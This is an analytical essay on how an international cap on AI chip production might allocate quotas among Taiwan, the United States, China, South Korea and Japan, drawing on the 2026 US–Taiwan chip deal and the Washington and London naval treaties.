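The United States and Taiwan already have a rule that links a chip quota to the place of production. It is part of an investment memorandum that their de facto embassies signed on 15 January 2026. A broader trade agreement followed in February. The quota exempts chips from duties under Section 232, an American law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Companies that build American fabs can import 2.5 times the planned capacity duty-free during construction and 1.5 times the completed capacity afterwards, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. They pay a reduced rate on imports above the quota, which Cheng Li-chun says will be no more than 15 percent and will not be added to other duties, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

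Suppose a company makes 100 units in Taiwan and starts building an American fab for 40. During construction it can import 2.5 × 40 = 100 units duty-free, which is everything it makes in Taiwan. Once the fab opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 × 40 = 60, so the rule rewards companies that keep building. To restore the allowance to 100, the company would have to start another fab with a planned capacity of 16 units, since 2.5 × 16 = 40.

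The 40 percent threshold that The Decoder reported follows from the lower ratio of 1.5. If s is the share of a company's capacity located in the United States, the allowance covers all of its Taiwanese output when 1.5 × s ≥ 1 − s, so s ≥ 0.4. The real threshold is lower, because TSMC also sells to customers outside the United States. If it sent half of its Taiwanese output to the United States, it would need only 25 percent of its capacity to be there.

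The target depends on the ratio. According to *Lutnick says Taiwan must help America produce up to half*, a MEXC News repost of a 2025 story and so a weak source, the Trump administration had considered making companies produce one chip in the United States for each one they imported. That ratio would cover all of a company's Taiwanese output only if the company made 50 percent of its chips in the United States, the share in Lutnick's first proposal.

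The deal limits a company's duty-free imports but not its production. TSMC could keep 100 units in Taiwan and reach the 40 percent threshold by adding about 67 in Arizona. Cheng described the arrangement in January as expansion "through addition, and even multiplication", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). Under a production cap of 100 units, the same threshold would require TSMC to make 60 in Taiwan and 40 in Arizona.

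Using the ratio as a production limit would be dangerous. In the sample industry, American fabs make 70 units and Taiwan makes 800, a ratio of more than 11 to 1. If the agreement limited Taiwan to 1.5 times American output, Taiwan could make only 105 units, and world output would fall to 305. Negotiators would therefore have to lower the ratio over many years.

A production cap should also count output instead of capacity. According to the Department of Commerce summary, the allowance for a completed fab depends on its capacity, so a half-empty fab would bring the same benefit as a full one. If the cap left production lines in Arizona idle, a company could satisfy a capacity-based rule without moving any production there.

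### Where the deal stood in late 2026

Taiwan's opposition-controlled parliament has not yet approved either text. Premier Cho Jung-tai said on 6 October that he would submit both once Washington finished a separate investigation into excess industrial capacity, according to UDN's *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART：待301調查底定再送立院*. The United States proposed tariffs from that investigation on 25 November, exempting chips and servers. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. A vote in Taipei before the spring therefore seems unlikely.

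The deal's duty-free allowance also has little effect so far, because few chip imports are taxed. Since January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced logic chips, but chips for American data centres are exempt. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of the year. The exemption probably also covers most AI chips that go from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging and come back. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

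Washington has continued to threaten a wider tariff. Lutnick said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duties and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Washington had still not announced the tariff by 26 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan is in no hurry for it. In June Cheng said "the later the better" and wanted the two sides to settle each company's quota and exemptions first, CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reported. The two sides were still negotiating the quotas in November.

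It is also hard to tell how much production the deal has moved. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. In October the economics minister counted about $200 billion from TSMC since Trump took office, and other companies had stated plans for $55 billion more. That $255 billion is only announced investment, and Cheng has said that the original figure was based on plans the companies already had. Customers' demand for American capacity may explain more of the expansion than a tariff not yet charged on AI chips.

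### Costs and delays in Arizona

Higher costs are a smaller obstacle than people once expected. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50 percent more than in Taiwan. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost between 5 and 20 percent more. The research firm TechInsights estimated that year that processing a wafer there cost less than 10 percent more. Machines make up much of a fab's cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere. TSMC still expects overseas plants to raise its costs as more of them open, but Chen reported that its first Arizona fab now adds to its profit.

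If a wafer costs $20,000 to make in Taiwan and yields 29 working processors, as in earlier examples, each processor costs about $690. Making it in Arizona for 20 percent more would add $138. That is much less than a hypothetical quota rent of $6,000 a chip, so TSMC would rather pay the extra cost than lose the quota.

A fab for the relocated chips would be expensive, but one might be enough. Fabs outside Taiwan would need to process about 18,000 more wafers a month to make a fifth of the high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2026, assuming each chip contains two processors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates that a 2-nanometre fab module for 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. By the same method, a fifth of the 2027 forecast would take about 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC originally planned to process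 a total of 50,000 a month at its first two Arizona fabs, but Apple and other customers want some of those wafers for phones and computers.

Building a fab takes longer than changing a quota. Wei said in October that the second Arizona fab would begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. It will make 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC has produced in Taiwan since late 2022. The company is also considering a site in Texas. In a filing there, it said it expected production at 2 nanometres or better in 2031, about six years after 2-nanometre production began in Taiwan.

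TSMC can add output in Taiwan faster than it can build abroad. It is converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. TSMC aims to have 30 percent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona, but that equals only about 10 percent of its current total capacity, according to the Financial Times, cited by The Decoder.

Staffing is another limit. TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, and the White House expects 10,000 direct jobs there eventually, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*. The company has more than 80,000 employees worldwide. Taiwan is asking Washington for a special visa programme, and it plans to raise billions of dollars for American industrial parks where suppliers could set up near the fabs (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*).

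Yield no longer seems to be a problem at the first Arizona fab, but packaging does. Just before a ground-breaking ceremony on 4 December, UDN's *台積電美國新廠4日擴建典禮倒數 業界四大預測一次看* (2026) reported that the industry was still waiting for details of when CoWoS packaging would start in Arizona. Wafers made in Arizona that need packaging in Taiwan are still exposed to a blockade of Taiwan, so they should not count toward a target for moving production until a plant elsewhere can package them.

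### Three ways to write the rule

**A falling share** would cut Taiwan's quota on a fixed schedule, for example by 2 percentage points a year for ten years, from 80 percent to 60. **A bonus for new sites** would set aside part of the cap, say 100 units, for new fabs outside Taiwan, taking it proportionally from every producer. Unlike a reserve for latecomers, the bonus would depend on a fab's location, so TSMC's plants in Arizona could receive it. **A maximum share** would bar any territory from making more than, say, 60 percent of the cap.

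The next table applies all three rules to a cap of 1,000. Under the first two, the new plants in Arizona, Texas and Hokkaido share the freed quota in proportion to their planned output. Under the third, everyone below the maximum shares it in proportion to last year's output.

| | Last year | Falling share, after ten years | Bonus for new sites | Maximum share of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 800 | 600 | 720 | 600 |
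| United States | 70 | 230 | 143 | 140 |
| South Korea | 50 | 50 | 45 | 100 |
| China | 80 | 80 | 72 | 160 |
| Japan | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| TSMC, all sites | 860 | 780 | 834 | 720 |

Under a falling share, Taiwan would lose all 200 units, while TSMC would recover 120 of them in Arizona. At the hypothetical rent, the company would lose $3.8 billion a year. Taiwan would lose more, because the jobs, the suppliers' orders and much of the tax would go to the United States with the 120 units. A fixed schedule gives TSMC time to build, but buyers would be short of chips if the new fabs opened late, because Taiwan's quota would already have fallen.

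A bonus spreads the loss of quota more widely. Taiwan gives up 80 of the 100 units and China gives up 8, although SMIC did not cause the world's dependence on Taiwan. TSMC loses only 26 units overall. However, the rule has no end point, so Taiwan's share could stay at 72 percent or fall further each time governments renewed the bonus. If governments added the 100 units to the cap instead, nobody would lose quota, but the world would make 10 percent more AI chips than the agreement intended.

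A maximum share is formally the most neutral option, because it does not mention Taiwan and could one day limit the United States. With proportional redistribution, however, China receives 80 of the 200 units Taiwan gives up, as much as it makes now, while Japan gets nothing. The United States would be unlikely to accept that in a rule meant to reduce the danger from China. Dividing the freed units according to planned output would reduce China's gain to 40. If governments also capped high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and used the same 60 percent limit, South Korea would have to give up quota too, because it makes far more than 60 percent of the world's HBM.

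All three would also add to the world's chipmaking capacity if they required new fabs, because Taiwan would still have the machines for its old 800 units while new sites installed machines for up to 200 more. Moving the machines instead of buying new ones would avoid this but would interrupt production for a long time.

The fairest version would probably start by giving all growth in the cap to sites outside Taiwan. If the cap rose by 5 percent a year, Taiwan would keep its 800 units and its share would still fall to 60 percent in about six years. If the cap did not grow, Taiwan's quota should fall only after a replacement fab has passed its yield tests and can package its chips outside Taiwan. The countries that gain production could compensate Taiwan for part of the rent it loses. On the invented figures, returning half the rent on 200 units would cost them $4.8 billion a year, or $3,000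 for each chip they gained the right to make.

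## Who would accept a freeze and who would refuse it

Others besides Taiwan would want something in return for their consent, because every rule for dividing the cap leaves some producer or government with far fewer units than another rule would. No company or government is known to have ranked these rules, so the preferences below are inferred from the number of units each would receive in the sample industry. The nearest thing to a stated preference is the dispute between the US and Taiwanese governments over moving production.

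### Which rule each party would prefer

The first table gives each producer's quota under five rules, with the highest figure in each row in bold. It leaves out equal awards, which Taiwan would probably reject, and equal losses, which everyone else would probably reject.

| Producer | Past output | Past output with 5% reserve | Credit for unfinished plants | Capacity | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
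| TSMC | **860** | 817 | 800 | 750 | 720 |
| Samsung | 50 | 47.5 | 85 | **100** | 80 |
| Intel | 10 | 34.5 | 8 | **75** | 50 |
| SMIC | 80 | 76 | 62 | 60 | **120** |
| Rapidus | 0 | 25 | **46** | 15 | 30 |

Every producer except TSMC would choose a baseline set by plans over one set by past output, but TSMC makes 86 percent of the chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would all choose capacity over plans, so they might jointly support a capacity baseline, even though it encourages companies to build fabs they can't use.

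Governments also care about which country is charged for a foreign-owned fab:

| Government | Past output, by territory | Past output, by parent | Plans, by territory | Plans, by parent | US–China parity | Falling Taiwanese share, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 800 | **860** | 600 | 720 | 556 | 600 |
| United States | 70 | 10 | 200 | 50 | 185 | **230** |
| China | 80 | 80 | 120 | 120 | **185** | 80 |
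| South Korea | 50 | 50 | 50 | **80** | 46 | 50 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 28 | **40** |

The United States and China would both gain if quotas were based on the production planned in each territory instead of past output. The United States would get 130 more units, China 40 and Japan 30, and all 200 would come from Taiwan. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the only voting members, so they could agree on a division that suits them both and still lack Taiwan's cooperation.

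A government would weigh money as well as units. If American buyers took 700 units and the cap added $6,000 to the price of each chip (both invented figures), they would pay about $34 billion more a year. Fabs in the United States would earn only $9.6 billion of quota rent on 200 units, although American chip designers might capture some of the rest. Washington would therefore probably need a reason other than money to accept a cap, such as safety or its lead over China.

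### When TSMC would profit from a cap

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) why companies may welcome a limit on their own output. In a competitive industry where the price just covers costs, a tax on each unit makes companies lose money until some of them close. If the government instead orders every company to produce less, the price rises above cost and the companies keep the difference, as long as no new company can enter. According to Yohe, in a comment with the same title, Buchanan and Tullock argued that regulated companies prefer limits on quantity and can press politicians for them. Main and Baird (1976), in another comment with that title, found a mistake in a separate example about two consumers, but the mistake does not affect the argument about companies.

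In the sample industry, quotas based on past shares would limit TSMC to 860 units instead of the 1,440 it plans. It would earn the same revenue as planned if the price rose by a factor of about 1.67 (1,440/860). Rapidus would have no quota, so it would earn nothing at any price.

Revenue is too strict a test, because TSMC would also save the cost of making the other 580 units. Its profit stays the same at this price:

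break-even price = running cost + (price without a cap − running cost) × planned output / quota

Suppose chips would sell for $20,000 without a cap, and running a finished fab costs $12,000 a chip. TSMC then breaks even on the cap if the price rises 27 percent, to about $25,400. The next table uses these invented figures and assumes that the cap raises the price to $26,000. Profits are in billions of dollars a year, before subtracting the cost of building the fabs, which the producers have already paid.

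| Producer | No cap | Quotas from past output | Quotas from plans | Break-even price with quotas from past output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 92.2 | 96.3 | 80.6 | $25,400 |
| SMIC | 15.4 | 9.0 | 13.4 | $36,000 |
| Samsung | 10.2 | 5.6 | 9.0 | $37,600 |
| Intel | 6.4 | 1.1 | 5.6 | $92,000 |
| Rapidus | 3.8 | 0 | 3.4 | None |
| Total | 128.0 | 112.0 | 112.0 | |

If quotas are based on past output, TSMC gains $4.2 billion and the other four producers lose $20.2 billion. Quotas based on plans would take an eighth of every producer's profit, and all five would break even at the same price, $28,000. This proportional rule gives producers a common interest in how scarce chips become, which might keep them united but would worry their customers. The table uses equal running costs for all producers, which makes Rapidus and SMIC look more profitable than they are.

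TSMC would gain more from a cap, and accept it more easily, if it had not yet spent the money on additional fabs. If a chip from a new fab costs $20,000 including an ordinary return on the investment, TSMC gives up nothing by not building the fab. The higher price on its 860 units would then be worth $41 billion a year. New fabs probably earn more than an ordinary return in the present shortage, so the real gain would be smaller.

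With the fabs already built, TSMC's gain from a cap could easily disappear. If Nvidia and other customers kept more than about a tenth of the $6,000 price rise, TSMC would earn less than without a cap. If governments taxed away half the rise, TSMC would lose $16.5 billion a year. It would also give up growth. If TSMC would otherwise have grown at its planned rate for six years instead of three, its break-even price would rise from $25,400 to $34,400.

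A very tight cap would also hurt TSMC. In *Political Economy of Quotas*, a paper published by the Cato Institute, foreign producers' profit under an import quota is a quadratic function of the quota when supply and demand are straight lines, so tightening the quota can raise profit at first and then reduce it. Suppose the price of a chip rises by $6 for each unit removed from the market. A cap of 500 units would raise the price to $29,000, but TSMC would make only 430 units and earn $58 billion. Any cap below about 930 units would leave it worse off than no cap. The ceiling in the MIRI draft, "replacement plus modest expansion", could be less than half of current output. TSMC would probably fight a cut that deep, even though it has the most to gain from a freeze.

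### A freeze on battleships

The United States, Britain and Japan faced a similar choice about warships in 1921, when all three had large building programmes. On 12 November, at a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Total tonnage would follow a ratio of 10 for the United States, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan.

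Hughes based the ratio on "existing naval strength". He included unfinished ships, counted according to how much work shipyards had done on them, as he explained in a State Department telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. On that basis, he wrote, Japan's share was nearer 5 than 6. He refused to consider "general assumptions of national needs", because every country could use them to justify more ships.

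Japan also based its claim on existing naval strength, but its delegates calculated a different ratio: 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Much of the gap between 50 and 70.5 probably came from how the unfinished American ships were counted. Negotiators would have the same argument over TSMC's half-built fabs in Arizona.

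The Japanese navy wanted 70 percent of American tonnage because its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender (Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994). The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's at a 70 percent ratio and 67 percent stronger at 60 percent. American planners made much the same calculation, so no ratio could reassure both navies.

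The battleship *Mutsu* caused a separate dispute. Hughes listed it for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio* reports that Japanese newspapers insisted it was already in commission. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, told Hughes on 2 December that the ship had entered commission two days earlier and had already steamed 500 miles. He warned that giving up both the *Mutsu* and the 70 percent ratio would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people". The minutes appear in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a later record by an American diplomat.

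Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the other two governments demanded more ships in return. The United States finished two more battleships, and Britain built two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each and scrapped four older ships. The exception for one ship left the three navies with five more battleships than Hughes had proposed, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The site also says that Britain had formalised orders for four huge ships a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain away. Last-minute orders for chipmaking machines could serve the same purpose.

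Kato accepted 60 percent in exchange for a limit on Pacific bases. Article XIX of the treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, barred the three countries from adding to their fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Formosa (now Taiwan). Without stronger bases, an American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan. Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse money for the bases anyway, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

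Countries seem to have been influenced more by how they expected to fare without a treaty than by their existing strength. Britain gave up a lead of 147 to 100 because it feared that a race would leave it in third place. Kato had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with American shipbuilding. By the same reasoning, China would be more willing to accept a small chip quota during its memory shortage than after it.

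Political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that tight budgets would have limited the fleets even without a treaty. John Maurer disagrees in his chapter of the book he edited with Goldstein. He points out that earlier talks had failed and that Britain had reluctantly decided during the winter of 1920–21 to compete.

### Why Japan left

Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, argued that a sovereign country was entitled to equality and that the treaty froze American superiority. He also argued that the United States could build ships quickly once a war began, so Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime. His superior, Kato Tomosaburo, overruled him but died in 1923, and opponents of the treaty gained influence in the navy.

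Japan's navy soon prepared for the next negotiation. According to Asada, a navy committee wanted the conference to coincide with the completion of Japan's programme of smaller warships in fiscal 1928, and the naval staff pressed for faster building so that Japan would start from a better position.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan 69.75 percent as much tonnage as the United States in smaller warships overall. In heavy cruisers, Japan's ratio would fall from 72.2 percent in 1935 to a little above 60 percent by 1938 as the United States finished building its own, according to the historian Roger Dingman in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Governments were to meet again after five years. Japan then demanded equality, failed to get it and walked out on 15 January 1936. The limits ended that December.

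Historians partly blame the ratio. Asada thinks it strengthened the navy's fixation on 70 percent and its belief that war with the United States was inevitable. According to The Japan Society's review of his later book, the refusal of 70 percent alienated much of the navy. But Japan stayed in the treaty for almost fourteen years under the same battleship ratio, so the ratio alone cannot explain why it left when it did.

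Dingman emphasises wider changes. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and after an attempted military coup nobody in Tokyo dared oppose the admirals. Governments that had cut naval budgets to save money now found that spending on ships helped their economies recover. American and British leaders also put less effort into saving the treaty. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria. Most plausibly, the ratio gave opponents of the treaty a grievance everyone could understand, and they became powerful enough to act on it because of events after 1930.

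### Four trades and the threat to leave

**Payments** could compensate producers that lose from a cap, but producers could not fund them alone. In the profit table, TSMC gains only about a fifth of what the others lose. The five together earn $16 billion less than without a cap, and governments that wanted the cap for safety would have to make up the difference.

A producer that was the only one to leave could earn much more than it would with no cap at all, because the other members' restraint would keep the price high. Suppose Samsung had a quota of 80 units but could make 160. By leaving, it could sell another 80 units at $26,000 a chip and earn an additional $9 billion a year. If its departure ended the cap for everyone and the price fell to $20,000, it would gain only $1.3 billion. A clause that released the other members whenever one left would therefore make compensation cheaper. Hughes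 privately suggested a similar clause in 1921, under which either the United States or Japan could end the naval agreement if the other fortified its Pacific islands. But one departure could then destroy the whole cap, so it might be better to let members raise production only as much as the departing country did.

Payments should also be yearly, so a country that leaves loses any later payments. They would suit Samsung better than China, which wants chips for reasons other than profit and could spend the money on chipmaking machines.

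**Guaranteed chips** would appeal more to a government worried about its supply. Japan might give up Rapidus's 30 units of quota if Taiwan promised to sell it 45 units a year. Leaving the agreement would then be hard for Japan, because it would lose the guaranteed supply and have no fab making AI chips. That would make the agreement more stable but leave Japan vulnerable if Taiwan or the United States broke the promise. A new fab takes about four years to build, and a reserve that covered Japan for that long would hold 180 units, nearly a fifth of a year's world output.

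A guarantee would probably end if the agreement containing it ended. After Japan left the naval talks in 1936, Britain proposed keeping the limits on Pacific bases as a separate treaty. The American diplomat Norman Davis called the limits "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had broken, according to Pell, and the officials at his meeting agreed not to negotiate. Japan should therefore want part of its reserve on its own territory from the start.

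Scheduled reviews could persuade a latecomer to accept a small quota now in the hope of a larger one later. They also give it a reason to build before each review, as the Japanese naval staff wanted to do in the 1920s, so new capacity should not count towards a larger quota.

The rule for a failed review matters just as much. If the old quotas continue, TSMC has no reason to compromise, but if they lapse, any country that wants the cap to end can refuse every proposal. A small automatic adjustment would put some pressure on both sides. For example, 1 percent of TSMC's quota, or about 9 units in the first year, could pass to smaller producers for each year without a deal.

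**A quota that shifts over time** gives a latecomer a reason to stay in the agreement. Suppose China's quota rises from 80 units to 120 over eight years. After four years it has 100, and it would lose the other 20 by leaving. At the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, those 20 units are worth about $1 billion a year. But if SMIC could make 240 units outside the agreement and the price stayed high, leaving would bring China an extra $6.7 billion a year. The promised growth would keep China in the agreement only if leaving also meant losing something worth more, such as access to foreign chips and equipment.

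A country has less to lose by leaving an agreement when its best years under it have passed. Under the 1930 treaty, Japan's share of heavy cruisers was due to fall after 1935, just as the next conference began, though it is hard to show that this influenced Japan's decision to leave. Taiwan would be in a similar position if its quota had to fall each year so that China's and Japan's could rise. Giving latecomers only the growth in the cap would avoid this, but if the cap stayed at 1,000 units, every increase for a latecomer would give Taiwan another reason to leave.
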